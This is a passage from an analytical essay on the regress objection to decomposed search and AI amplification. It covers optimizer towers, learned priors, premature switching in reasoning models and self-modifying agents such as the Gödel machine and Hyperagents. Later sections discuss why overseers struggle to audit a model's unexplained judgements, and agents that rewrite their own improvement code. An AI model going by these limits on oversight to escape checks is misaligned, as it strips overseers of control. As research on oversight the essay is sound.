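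Fixing the score doesn't help with the domino puzzle. A worker who tries placements one by one does rule each one out, so even an accurate measure of progress would keep rising until the budget ran out. Hedging between defaults would help this worker only if one of them led to the question about colours, and none of the four described above does.

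## Whether less is at stake at higher levels

An objector can also ask how carefully people have to choose a default. One reply is that each higher-level choice matters less than the choice below it, so after a few levels people can choose carelessly and lose very little. If true, this helps with the warrant version of the objection as well as the termination version, because it explains why stopping is acceptable. It doesn't affect the difficulty version, since the lowest meta-level question could still be as hard as the original problem.

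The reply combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that all the further levels together can save only a limited amount of time. The second is that each level saves less than the one below. The first is easy to prove in simple cases, but identifying the level at which carelessness becomes harmless also requires the second.

### A limit on what further levels can save

In the example with 32 approaches, perfect advice saves 15.5 of the 16.5 hours that random testing takes on average, and the successful test takes the remaining hour. Advice from all levels together can't save more than that. Suppose each consultation takes at least an hour. A worker who pays for n of them uses at least n + 1 hours in total, which beats random testing only if

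n + 1 < 16.5.

So at most 15 consultations can pay for themselves. It makes no difference whether the worker asks one helper 15 questions or starts a chain in which each helper consults another about how to answer. A chain of 16 levels takes longer than random testing, however good the advice is. (If the number of consultations depends on what the helpers find, the limit is 15.5 on average, for the same reason that optimal policies stop.)

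The limit on consultations depends on how long the default takes, so it is highest where workers most need advice. If listing domino placements would take 10,000 hours and the short proof takes one hour, up to 9,998 one-hour consultations could still save time. If the default might never finish, only the budget limits the number of consultations.

A careless choice can also do harm, even when the possible gains are limited. If bad advice about the order of testing put the working approach last, the search would take 32 hours, 15.5 more than random testing, so the worker can lose as much time as perfect advice would save. Advice to strike approaches off the list could be worse, since the worker might never test the one that works.

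### When gains shrink and when they don't

Level 1 is the question of which approach to test, level 2 is the question of how to answer that, and so on. Suppose a search takes 16.5 hours with no levels added. Adding level 1 saves 8 hours, and levels 2 to 5 save a further 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 hours, but each level takes an hour. The first three levels are worth adding, the fourth breaks even and the fifth wastes half an hour. A worker who stops after three needs 16.5 − 14 + 3 = 5.5 hours. Wrongly adding the fifth loses only half an hour, so thinking hard about whether to add it would be pointless.

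But these gains are only one way of dividing up the 15.5 hours.

| Pattern | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Total saved | After paying for five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Equal | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Rising | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15.5 | 10.5 |

If the gains are equal at every level, the fifth level matters as much as the lowest. If the gains rise, level 1 on its own loses half an hour, so a worker who stops at the first level that brings no net saving will stop there and miss a net saving of 10.5 hours. Both chains still end after five levels because there is nothing left to save, but the higher levels need care in both.

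There is some reason to expect smaller gains at higher levels, since a higher-level choice affects the result only through the choices below it, and its influence may weaken on the way down. If a change halves at each step, 1/32 of it is left after five steps. Depending on the system, a change may instead grow, and if it doubles at each step, it is 32 times as large after five.

### Towers of optimizers

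Machine learning researchers have built a literal version of the regress. To train a neural network, developers adjust its weights w, the numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce its error f. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly computes the direction in which the error falls fastest and moves the weights that way:

new w = w − α · ∂f/∂w.

The step size α controls how far they move. If it is too small, training takes too long, and if it is too large, the weights jump around without settling. Developers often find a good value by trial and error. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, instead used gradient descent to adjust the step size during training:

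new α = α − κ · ∂f/∂α.

With this rule, α grows when two successive steps point in similar directions and shrinks when they point in opposite directions, which suggests that the last step went too far. But somebody has to choose κ. In AIhub's *#NeurIPS2022 outstanding paper* (2022), the researchers raise this objection themselves. They answer that another copy of gradient descent can adjust κ, a further copy can adjust that copy's step size, and so on. As levels are added, they say, the values a person picked at the top "matter less and less".

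The 2019 experiments used a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits in one pass through the data. With α fixed at 0.01, it reached 77.5% accuracy. Letting one extra level adjust α raised this to 88.4%, almost as good as starting again with the step size that the extra level had found (88.8%). Chandra and colleagues then added more levels, gave them all the same starting value, and varied that value. Each added level made the result roughly ten times less sensitive to a starting value that was too small. Beyond five or six levels, adding more made no visible difference, and they considered three or four enough.

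This is good evidence that less is at stake at higher levels, but only in one direction, because every tower did poorly when the starting value was above 100. The researchers suspect that small steps leave a steady signal that the steps should be larger, whereas huge steps make the error too erratic for any level to learn from. Because all the levels started at the same value, the experiment shows how well a tower performs with a bad value at every level, but doesn't isolate the effect of the value at the top.

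Chandra, Xie and colleagues (2022) published a revised version, also called *Gradient Descent*, that includes a network for classifying small photographs and one that predicts Tolstoy's text character by character. Taller towers again worked better when the bottom step size was bad, and each level added only 1–2% to the running time, whereas an hour's consultation adds about 6% to a 16.5-hour search. On a much larger image network, a bottom step size of 10⁻⁶ gave 91.5% error without a tower and 11% with one extra level. A second extra level helped when the step size was 10⁻², which is much too high for that network.

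But the 2022 version doesn't repeat the tenfold figure, and it reports that training broke down on networks larger than the digit recogniser if the upper levels' values started too high. Chandra and colleagues therefore set those values by hand, using one scheme when the bottom step size was low and another when it was high. They could choose the bottom step size carelessly only because they had set the values above it with care.

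A recent method with two levels has the same asymmetry. According to *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026), the lower level's step size can waste many rounds if it starts too low and risks divergence if it starts too high. The upper level corrects this step size as it runs, but its own step size stays at 0.01 unless the paper states otherwise. People would leave the upper step size fixed if less were at stake at higher levels, but using one value throughout doesn't test whether another would have done worse.

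### What one result reveals about the level above

Statisticians have a related argument about hierarchical models, in which some unknown quantities depend on others. For example, a pupil's test score depends on the pupil's ability, which depends partly on the school's average, which depends partly on the district's average. Suppose district averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, as do school averages around their district's average, pupils' abilities around their school's average, and scores around the pupil's ability. Then a single score reduces the variance of our estimate by 75% for the pupil's ability, 50% for the school average and 25% for the district average. Prem Goel and Morris DeGroot proved in 1981 that, by many standard measures, data carry less information about parameters at higher levels of such a model.

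If our initial guess for the district average is 10 points too low, our estimate of the pupil's ability will be only 2.5 points too low on average after we see the score. This supports the view that high-level mistakes matter less. But seeing the score also raises our guess for the district by only 2.5 points on average, so that guess is still 7.5 points too low. A high-level mistake may therefore do little harm on any one problem, but we also learn little about the mistake by solving that problem.

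Mistakes at high levels can also accumulate. Berger, Strawderman and Tang (2005), in *Posterior propriety and admissibility of hyperpriors in normal hierarchical models*, warn that statisticians often choose their assumptions about high-level parameters casually. As the number of such parameters grows, "the effects of casual choices can multiply" and make the results considerably worse. In an extreme but not uncommon case, the wrong assumption produces "probabilities" that add up to infinity, so the analysis gives no valid probabilities.

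### Tuning the method that does the tuning

Bayesian optimization is a popular method for finding good settings for machine learning programs. It builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose which settings to try next. The method also has its own settings, and Wang and de Freitas (2014) call choosing them "notoriously hard" in *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters*. If less were at stake at this level, the usual defaults should do almost as well as carefully chosen values.

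In *Towards Assessing the Impact of Bayesian Optimization's Own Hyperparameters*, Lindauer, Feurer and colleagues (2019) tested three versions of Bayesian optimization on three families of problems, including choosing the settings of small neural networks. Tuning the method separately for each problem substantially improved its performance in all nine combinations. On one standard test problem, the default settings had spent far too many trials exploring.

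They then tuned the method on all but one problem in a family and tested it on the one left out. The tuned method did significantly better than the default in five of the nine combinations. Settings tuned on one family and used on another did at least as well as the default in 12 of 18 cases. So some of the gain carries over to new problems, but not reliably.

This is a counterexample to the claim that people can ignore everything above the lowest meta-level choice. It doesn't show whether the gains shrink at higher levels, because the researchers didn't compare the gain from tuning Bayesian optimization with the gain from using it. They also gave the tuning program up to two days per run to improve searches of only 100 trials each. This was practical because the trials took little computation and the researchers could measure success against known best answers. Lindauer and colleagues say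 that neither condition holds in most applications.

Willemsen, van Nieuwpoort and van Werkhoven (2025), in *Tuning the Tuner*, offer newer evidence from one level further up. They studied programs that search for the fastest version of a piece of code for a particular graphics processor. A search algorithm chooses which version to try. Above that, somebody chooses the algorithm's settings, which developers in this field almost never tune. The researchers tuned four algorithms on 12 combinations of code and processor. Compared with average settings, the best ones improved the algorithms' scores by 94.8% on average. A wider search for settings, covering three of the algorithms, raised the improvement to 204.7%, and the gains held on 12 combinations not used for tuning. Those had new processors but the same four pieces of code, so the test gives little evidence about new kinds of code.

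The stakes varied greatly between algorithms. On a scale where random search scores 0 and finding the best version immediately scores 1, the wider tuning added 1.002 to one algorithm's score (scores can be negative) and only 0.195 to another's. At the next level up, Willemsen and colleagues used the same four algorithms to search for good settings. All four did very well after an initial delay, so the choice between them seems to have mattered little. In this case, the stakes seem to have been high one level above the search and low at the next, although four algorithms are a small sample.

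Developers of training methods still treat settings as important. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes two tracks in the AlgoPerf benchmark. Entrants can try several settings on each task in one track, but must use a single configuration on all nine tasks in the other. The single-configuration track exists because trying many settings is often too expensive in large training jobs. Having separate tracks would make little sense if a method's settings hardly affected its results.

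### Choosing the wrong list

The stakes can also increase at higher levels, when a choice there determines which options anyone will consider. Suppose there are two lists of 32 approaches, each based on a different way of describing the problem, and the one working approach is equally likely to be on either. Each approach takes an hour to test, so testing a wrong approach first wastes one hour, while searching the wrong list to the end wastes 32. Finding the working approach by testing all 64 in random order takes 32.5 hours on average, and knowing the right list reduces this to 16.5. That saves 16 hours, slightly more than the 15.5 hours then saved by knowing which approach on the list works.

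A worker who knows about both lists can at least switch, but the worker listing domino placements doesn't know that another description exists. Better advice about which placement to try first can't make up for this.

Bayesian optimization has a similar weakness. Its theoretical guarantees assume that the user has correctly specified what kinds of function the unknown function might be. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019) says that the method therefore moves the tuning problem "one level up", and that existing ways of estimating the function's settings during the search can get stuck. The paper's algorithm enlarges the set of possible functions over time, which guarantees that the search eventually converges to the best answer. A worker could likewise start with a short list and add new kinds of approach as the old ones fail, but there is no rule for thinking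 of colours comparable to the algorithm's mathematical rule for enlarging its set.

Early commitments also hurt AI agents that design other agents. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), agents had to build new agents for tasks such as fixing software. The weaker ones often settled on a minimal design too soon and stopped improving it. The best designs for the software tasks were also simple, so simplicity wasn't the mistake. The stronger agents put more computation into the design and tested it less often. This is only a correlation, but it is evidence against choosing a design carelessly and leaving the rest to the agent that uses it.

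### One rule for a thousand problems

Higher-level choices also matter more when people reuse them. A rule that saves 12 hours on one problem is worth at most 12 hours of thought, but one that saves 12 hours on each of 1,000 problems is worth up to 12,000. Reuse also raises the limit on useful consultations. Random testing on 1,000 problems with 32 approaches each takes 16,500 hours on average, and perfect advice would reduce this to 1,000, so nearly 15,500 one-hour consultations could take less time than they save, compared with 15 for a single problem.

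If gains shrink steadily, though, reuse makes few additional levels worthwhile. Suppose level 1 saves 7.75 hours per problem, each further level saves half as much as the one below it, and each consultation takes an hour. Three levels are then worth adding for a single problem. For 1,000 problems, 13 are worth adding, provided that one consultation at each level serves them all. Reuse multiplies each level's gain by 1,000 but adds only ten levels, because halving a gain ten times reduces it about a thousandfold.

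Finding a good rule can take so much work that only heavy reuse justifies it. Willemsen and colleagues spent about 962 hours of computing time recording how every version of their code performed, and another 172 hours tuning the four algorithms on those records. If the better settings saved an hour on each later search, it would take 1,134 searches to recover that time. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) studied AI systems that design question-answering agents. On two standard sets of questions, the best design method cost less per correct answer than ready-made agents only after about 15,000 questions. *MetaAgent* (2025) found that designing a team of agents once for a whole type of task was cheaper than designing a new team for every case.

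Reuse also spreads mistakes. A rule that wastes half an hour per problem is hardly worth correcting for one problem, but it wastes 500 hours over 1,000. Someone who looks at the problems one at a time may never notice, because half an hour is small compared with the ordinary variation between searches. The mistake is much easier to find by comparing results across many problems, which developers can do when they train a model on earlier problems.

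## Learned priors about what to try

People who have solved many problems can often quickly sense which approach to a new one will work. A learned prior is a tendency, learned from earlier problems, to rate some approaches as more promising than others. It gives defenders of decomposed search another reply to the regress objection. When a worker asks "what should I try next?", the helper answers from experience instead of starting another search, so the chain of questions ends in a judgement. This answers the termination version of the objection, and it also answers the difficulty version if the judgement takes seconds and is right often enough.

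Chess shows how much such judgements can help. In 1997, IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by only 3.5 games to 2.5. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) says that Deep Blue considered 200 million positions a second and Kasparov three. He must have been extremely good at picking which positions to think about, or at judging the ones he picked. But he had played since childhood, so his quick judgements relied on years of slow work.

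### The AlphaZero pattern

AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned to play Go without studying human games. Its successor AlphaZero also used the method for chess and shogi. Christiano explains the method in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a 2017 post. AlphaGo Zero learns two functions of the current board. The prior p predicts which move the program will eventually choose, and the value function v predicts who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, using p to find moves worth examining and v to estimate the result without playing to the end.

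The program then trains p to predict the move that the search chose. A better p makes the next search more effective, and p learns from that search in turn. A Go position typically has about 250 legal moves, so 1,600 steps can cover every first move but only a small fraction of the 62,500 sequences of two moves. If p could narrow every position to three moves, the same 1,600 steps would be enough for every sequence of up to six. (The real search is less even than this, and follows some lines much further than others.)

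The program starts with a nearly useless prior p, so nobody has to know in advance which moves are promising. This weakens the regress objection's assumption that a good choice requires an equally good choice one level up.

Christiano proposes that amplification can work the same way. The model that answers the subquestions takes the place of p, and the tree of subquestions takes the place of the search. Distillation then trains the model to reach the tree's answer directly. If the tree sometimes takes hours to work out which lemma to try, the distilled model might learn to suggest one in seconds.

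Charlie Steiner pointed out a weakness in this comparison in a comment on the post. Every game of Go ends with a winner, even if both players move at random, and this keeps p tied to real outcomes. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. When the task is to prove a lemma, a correct proof can serve as the win. But when the task is to judge whether a line of research is promising, the training signal may come only from the tree's own evaluations, in which case the model will learn the tree's mistakes too.

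### Wei Dai's question about insight

When Christiano invited criticism of amplification online in 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked whether amplification could reproduce the kind of creative insight where someone thinks about a problem for hours or years and a solution suddenly comes to mind. Dai guessed that the brain is testing ways of thinking about the problem, guided by learned rules of thumb. But people can't inspect those rules of thumb, so they can't write them down as subquestions for helpers.

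Christiano answered that he wanted safe counterparts to particular AI techniques, such as reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, rather than a copy of every human ability. He argued that if a reinforcement learner can become creative, so can an amplified system, because the tree can carry out the same search. Dai replied that the search would take exponentially long. Christiano pointed to AlphaZero, which faces an exponentially large tree of possible moves but explores only a small part of it at a time.

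William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, set out how this might work for strings of zeros and ones. Suppose the task is to find the one 20-bit string that meets some condition. The tree first checks all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings. After the tree has done this for many such problems, the developers train a model on the results, and the model learns which branches the search can skip. The next tree uses this model to search longer strings in fewer steps than checking every string would take.

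Dai doubted that the next tree could use what the model had learned. In his example, the condition depends on a second string t, and the model has learned that the first bit of the solution almost always matches the parity of t (whether t contains an odd or even number of ones). A worker with a 21-bit problem asks one copy of the model for a solution starting with 0 and another for one starting with 1. This fixes the only bit the model had learned to predict, so neither copy can use what it learned to narrow the search through its remaining 1,048,576 strings.

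Saunders suggested asking about each branch before searching it: "How likely is the search on [partial solution] to return a complete solution?" The model can learn to answer this quickly without being able to explain its answer, and the worker searches the likelier branch first. As Saunders noted, this shortens the average search but not the longest one. If the parity rule is right 95% of the time, the worker checks about 577,000 strings on average instead of about 1,049,000. A rule about one bit can't do much better than halve the average search, so shortening it much further requires the model to have good judgement at many branches.

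Dai objected that the question assumes the rule of thumb has a particular form, which the designers know. The model might instead have learned to run some algorithm G on t and check G's guesses in order. Saunders replied that the model doesn't need to carry over every rule, only enough to keep extending the search. He added that a model that can run G for one length might also be able to run it for the next.

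I think Dai's objection is better understood as being about training than about form. If a model could answer Saunders's question accurately for every partial string, a worker could find the solution one bit at a time, whatever the model was doing internally. But nothing in the proposal guarantees that a model trained on 20 bits will answer accurately for 21. Saunders said a concrete example would be useful, of a problem that people can solve but where rules learned on small cases don't carry over. Reversing a cryptographic hash function wouldn't count, because people can't do that either.

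### Twenty-one judgements in a row

Small errors add up when a worker has to follow many judgements in a row. Suppose the model picks the correct branch 90% of the time at each of 21 bits, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it makes no mistakes is

0.9²¹ ≈ 11%.

With 99% accuracy, it is 0.99²¹ ≈ 81%.

A worker who can go back does much better. After checking the string that follows the model's advice at every bit, the worker can check the 21 strings that depart from the advice once, then those that depart from it twice, and so on. At 90% accuracy, this gives:

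| Departures from the advice | Strings to check | Chance that they include the solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 11% |
| Up to 1 | 22 | 36% |
| Up to 2 | 232 | 65% |
| Up to 3 | 1,562 | 85% |
| Up to 4 | 7,547 | 95% |

A full search would cover 2,097,152 strings, so a fairly unreliable prior can save nearly all the work when checking a string takes little time. But if each string is a research plan that takes a month to test, 1,562 of them are far too many, and the worker needs better advice. At 99% accuracy, the first 22 plans include the solution about 98% of the time.

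These figures depend heavily on the mistakes being independent. On an unfamiliar kind of problem, a model may be wrong about most of the branches for the same reason. The solution would then depart from the model's advice more than ten times, and the worker would do better to check strings at random.

### An ability stored in one brain

In 2016, Christiano himself described a limit on what decomposition can recover. Suppose a person's brain stores a random function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn a value of f is to read the string to the person, one bit per second, and hear the answer. Each worker in the tree is a copy of this person with N seconds.

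If N is 900 (15 minutes), no worker can hear a string of 901 bits. Workers can ask helpers about shorter strings, but because f is random, those answers carry no information about the longer one. Adding helpers or levels doesn't help, because the tree still uses f only on strings of up to 900 bits. Distillation doesn't help either, because the model learns from the tree. The tree can only guess on 901-bit strings and is right half the time, whereas the same person with 16 minutes would always be right.

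Christiano called this an obstruction, meaning a boundary that amplification can't cross from below. He thought its importance depends on what f is about. If the bits are arbitrary, nothing is lost, since any other random bits would work as well. In the worst case, f contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, and a system without it might lose to a competitor that has it.

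An expert's sense of which approaches are promising would belong to this worst case. But an expert's judgement has patterns, and helpers might recover some of them from shorter questions. The argument therefore proves that some abilities are out of reach, but not that mathematical judgement is one of them. It also doesn't rule out a model acquiring good judgement in another way. AlphaGo Zero didn't need access to a Go master's knowledge, because it could learn from winning and losing.

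### Learning which computation to run

Callaway and colleagues tested this kind of learning on metareasoning directly. Calculating the exact value of a computation takes too long, because it depends on everything the reasoner might do afterwards. But that value, before costs, lies between two quantities that are easier to estimate. The lower one is the benefit of doing one computation and then deciding at once. The upper one is the benefit of perfect information, which is 15.5 hours in the example with 32 approaches. The researchers' program estimates the value of a computation as

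w₁ · (benefit of this computation alone) + w₂ · (benefit of perfect information) + w₃ · (benefit of perfect information about the options it concerns) − w₄ · (its cost).

The first three weights add up to one, so the program has only three numbers to learn. It learns them by trial and error on thousands of simulated problems.

In one test, the program had to choose among two to five options after simulating some of them, much like the choice between A and B that Hay and colleagues analysed. It achieved 99.1% of the best possible score, compared with about 91% for the short-sighted rule that looks one computation ahead. On small planning problems, it achieved 98.4%. Callaway and colleagues could not compare it with the optimum on larger ones, because computing the optimum would have taken more than six hours.

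Callaway and colleagues also included the time the program spends choosing. In their imaginary emergency, a manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and each simulation of one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. With 30 cities, the program needed about three milliseconds to choose the next simulation. Even when they allowed 3.6 seconds per choice, the program's choices led to better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities. Premise 3 is plainly false here, since choosing a simulation takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to run it.

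That comparison leaves out training. Callaway and colleagues recommend the method for problems that come up often enough to justify the training. The program also needs an exact model of what each computation might reveal. Someone has to list the computations for it, so it can decide which city to simulate next but can't suggest a different kind of simulation.

Language models reduce the need for an exact model because they can rate approaches described in words. *MIRAGE* (2026) trained a language model to choose among 20 perspectives for answering a question. A second model answered the question from each chosen perspective, and a majority vote decided the final answer. The training used 5,700 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, and rewarded correct answers and using fewer perspectives. The trained selector beat a random choice of eight perspectives by 10.9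 percentage points. So a model can learn something about which approaches to choose, at least when the list is fixed and the answers are known.

### Switching too early

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, repeatedly choose what to try next without outside input. They often signal a change of approach with a word such as "alternatively". *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied how well two early open reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, made these choices. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, wrong answers contained 418% more changes of approach than correct ones and were 225% longer.

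Part of this gap must come from difficulty, since harder problems lead to both more switching and more errors. Wang and colleagues therefore used other models to judge whether each abandoned line of thought could have led to the right answer. Over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one such line. In one case the first idea was sound, but the model dropped it after 411 tokens (words or pieces of words), wrote about 7,270 more, and finished with a guess.

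The 70% figure is probably too high. In a test, the judging method wrongly approved about 18% of bad lines of thought. If these errors are independent, an answer with only six bad lines has a 70% chance of containing at least one that the judges approve. The judges also saw the correct answer, which makes it much easier to recognise a promising start.

Better evidence comes from an intervention. Wang and colleagues reduced the odds of words that signal a switch by a factor of about twenty for the first 600 tokens of each new line of thought. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 73.8% to 74.8%. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to finish each idea instead lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%. The gains are modest, and the test has only 30 problems (with 32 attempts at each), but QwQ also improved a little on two other tests.

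A crude fixed rule improved on a learned habit here, which is notable for the regress objection. These models had learned to judge when an approach was failing, but on hard problems they seem to have judged too soon. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports a similar pattern in smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Premature switching increased with difficulty and was more common in wrong answers. The paper also points out that switching is useful, since a model that never switched would be stuck with its first idea.

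### When training rarely shows the right choice

Learning when to switch depends on what happens during training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this in a text game where they could calculate the right decision. A player finds a locked chest, a key and a hammer. The key normally works four times out of five, but 5% of chests have a changed lock that only the hammer opens. If the key fails twice, the probability that the lock has changed is

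0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) ≈ 57%,

and the hammer is the better bet.

The researchers trained small language models on nine million games by a scripted player who switched tools with exactly the calculated probability. Reinforcement learning then improved the models' choices about both when to persist with the key and when to give up on it. It raised the probability of trying the hammer after two failures from 56% to 77%, and lowered it after one failure, when the key is still the better choice, from 22% to 10%.

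Other models were trained on games with fewer timely switches. Nine out of ten reinforcement learning runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch when timely switches made up one in 23 of the decisions after two failures, but none of 90 runs did when they made up one in 232 or fewer. Using the key still won most games, so reinforcement learning kept rewarding it, and the already small probability of choosing the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half.

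The reason is that this training method compares a group of attempts at the same problem. A group can teach the switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If each attempt does so with probability p, the chance that a group of N attempts contains such a success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Adding up these chances over a whole run predicts quite well whether the run will learn. About 35 expected successful groups gave even odds of learning, and about 80 gave a 90% chance. If p is one in 10,000 and a group has 16 attempts, reaching 35 expected successful groups takes about 22,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts. A normal run in the experiment had 102,400 attempts. With four to eight times the normal budget, 15 out of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

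So training moves the search for a good approach earlier rather than removing it, and spreads the effort over many later problems. This answers the difficulty version well when a model already tries the right approach occasionally. But a model might try an approach like the question about colours in the domino puzzle only once in a billion attempts. The same training could then need tens of billions of attempts, and might make the question even rarer in the meantime.

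Runs that learned to switch tools usually did so for all nine tested pairs of tools and obstacles. One run never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The lesson "try the other tool" therefore generalized to a case where it had never succeeded. But the other tool was always next to the obstacle, and the largest of these models had only 85 million parameters, so it is hard to say how far such lessons generalize in research.

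### Unfamiliar problems and the choice of training problems

A prior that is wrong about an unfamiliar problem can be worse than none. If a ranking of the 32 approaches puts the working one above any given failing one only 30% of the time, the search takes 22.7 hours on average, compared with 16.5 hours in random order. A worker could limit the damage by testing approaches in random order some of the time, but could not tell how much time to spend this way without suspecting that the problem was unfamiliar.

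Which problems are unfamiliar to a model depends on which ones its developers used for training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed only how often the early games showed a timely switch, and the same reinforcement learning then made models either more likely to switch or more likely to stick with the key. Developers may also favour problems with quick, clear answers because those are the easiest to train on. A model that learns only from such problems might underrate approaches that take months to show results.

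Amplification makes this harder, because a stronger tree receives questions that no earlier model was given. In the 2018 discussion, Christiano accepted that developers would need some guarantee about questions they can't yet collect examples of. He said this was clearly pretty hard, but that it looked significantly easier than the whole problem of making AI safe.

An objector can add that "which problems should we train on?" is another meta-level question. As with defaults, the developers can answer it once for many later problems. This deals with the termination version of the regress objection but not the warrant version.

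### Whether an overseer can examine the judgement

Decomposed search is supposed to let people supervise the steps of the reasoning, but a learned prior adds a step that rates approaches without giving reasons, and those ratings determine which approaches anybody looks at. Dai thought this created a dilemma for amplification. Breaking tasks into small enough pieces to keep the system safe removes abilities that depend on judgements nobody can break down, while using larger pieces preserves those abilities but makes the system unsafe. Christiano again replied that he was only trying to match particular techniques. Saunders, too, acknowledged that imperfectly learned rules of thumb might cause safety problems.

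Splitting the judgement into small steps wouldn't necessarily make it easier to supervise. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a reply to Christiano on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He imagined workers who each carry out small parts of Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks, without understanding the method or the thoughts it is part of. Even well-meaning workers couldn't tell whether the whole system was using the method for good or evil, so the system could still do harm.

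Overseers can still check a prior's record without understanding how the prior works. If a model assigns each of 200 approaches a 10% chance of success, about 20 of them should succeed. But this check covers only approaches that somebody has tested, and low-rated approaches usually go untested. Suppose workers test the eight highest-rated approaches out of 32 on each of 1,000 problems, and all eight fail on 300 of them. On 100 of those 300 problems, exactly one of the 24 rejected approaches would have worked, and the other 200 problems have no solution. The record shows eight failures for each of the 300 problems, so overseers cannot use it to identify the 100 that a rejected approach would have solved.

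To tell them apart, the overseer has to spend time on approaches that the model rates as unpromising. Testing one randomly chosen rejected approach on each of the 300 problems, at an hour per test, takes 300 hours and finds about four of the 100 missed solutions. Four examples are enough to show that the model wrongly rejects some approaches, but they give only a rough idea of how often and may not be enough to work out why.

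## Systems that revise their own way of choosing

If overseers find that a model wrongly rejects some approaches, its way of choosing has to change. In the replies so far, the next level up makes that change, such as a helper, a designer or a training program. But one system could use the same abilities to work on both the problem and its own way of working. Nobody would then have to build a further level to improve its choices.

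### An endless tower on a finite machine

An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions. In the early 1980s, Brian Cantwell Smith designed 3-Lisp, a programming language whose interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program. That interpreter needs an interpreter too, and so on. Wand and Friedman's *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* describes the result as an infinite tower. The tower lets a program put some of its own code one level up, where that code can inspect and change how the rest of the program runs. A programmer can use this to write a debugger, for example, without special access to the language's underlying implementation.

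des Rivières (1984), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, explains how a finite machine can run such a tower. Call the user's program level 0, its interpreter level 1, and so on. An ordinary program leaves the interpreters alone, so from level 2 upwards each interpreter processes only the standard interpreter's code, in the standard way. des Rivières calls these levels "boring". If a program puts its own code on level 1, level 2 has something new to process, but level 3 and everything above it are still boring. The machine can skip the boring levels because it already knows what they would do.

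The machine starts by treating every level from 2 up as boring. If the program needs a higher level, the machine computes the state that level would have reached by then and continues from there. When the level becomes boring again, the machine drops it. Dropping levels matters because each one can make a program at least ten times slower, so a program that needed two extra levels throughout could take at least 100 times as long.

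A worker could treat meta-level questions the same way, following a default at every level and going up only when the problem requires it. As with Lipman's fixed point, there can be infinitely many levels without anyone having to work through them all. A program that keeps calling on higher levels may still run forever, and des Rivières doesn't require the machine to finish such a program. Someone also has to build the processor that runs the lowest levels directly, because the tower doesn't supply one. A program that has changed a higher level may have left what des Rivières calls a "time bomb" there, so it is hard to tell when the machine can safely ignore that level.

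The comparison breaks down because an interpreter succeeds if it carries out instructions correctly, while a worker can correctly follow a standard procedure for choosing subquestions and still choose badly.

### Proving that a change will help

3-Lisp lets a program change how it runs but doesn't help it find changes worth making. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is designed to find them by proof. According to *Goedel Machines*, its initial software contains a problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and what counts as success. While the solver works, the proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the software, together with a proof that switching to it soon is better than continuing to look for another. As *The New AI* explains, such a proof shows that no alternative the machine might find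 later is worth waiting for, so it also settles the next-level question of whether to look for a better change first. The machine then makes the change, which can replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher. But the designers have to provide the first proof searcher. They can base it on Levin search, though finding a useful proof may then take far too long. The machine also never makes a helpful change unless it can prove from its axioms that the change would help. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* acknowledges that nobody had yet built a practical version, and that doing so would probably require a thoughtful choice of axioms and proof searcher.

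### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) replaces proofs with tests. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, tries the edited versions on programming problems and keeps them in an archive. Skill at programming also helps the agent edit its own code, so it can get better at improving itself. But a fixed, hand-written step uses the test results to determine what to change next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, consider this step a bottleneck. They use the regress objection to reject adding a higher-level agent to improve it, since this "merely shifts the issue upward" and leads to an infinite regress.

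Their solution merges the levels. In their terms, a task agent solves the task and a meta agent edits agents. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both, so the meta agent can edit itself as well as the task agent. Both agents call existing language models, sometimes different ones, and these models never change.

A run starts with one very simple hyperagent. Its task agent makes a single call to a language model, and its meta agent has little more to go on than an instruction to modify any part of the code. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, the parent produces an edited copy of itself, and the copy takes the tests and joins the archive if it runs. A fixed rule picks the parent at random, giving each candidate the weight

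w = s / (1 + n),

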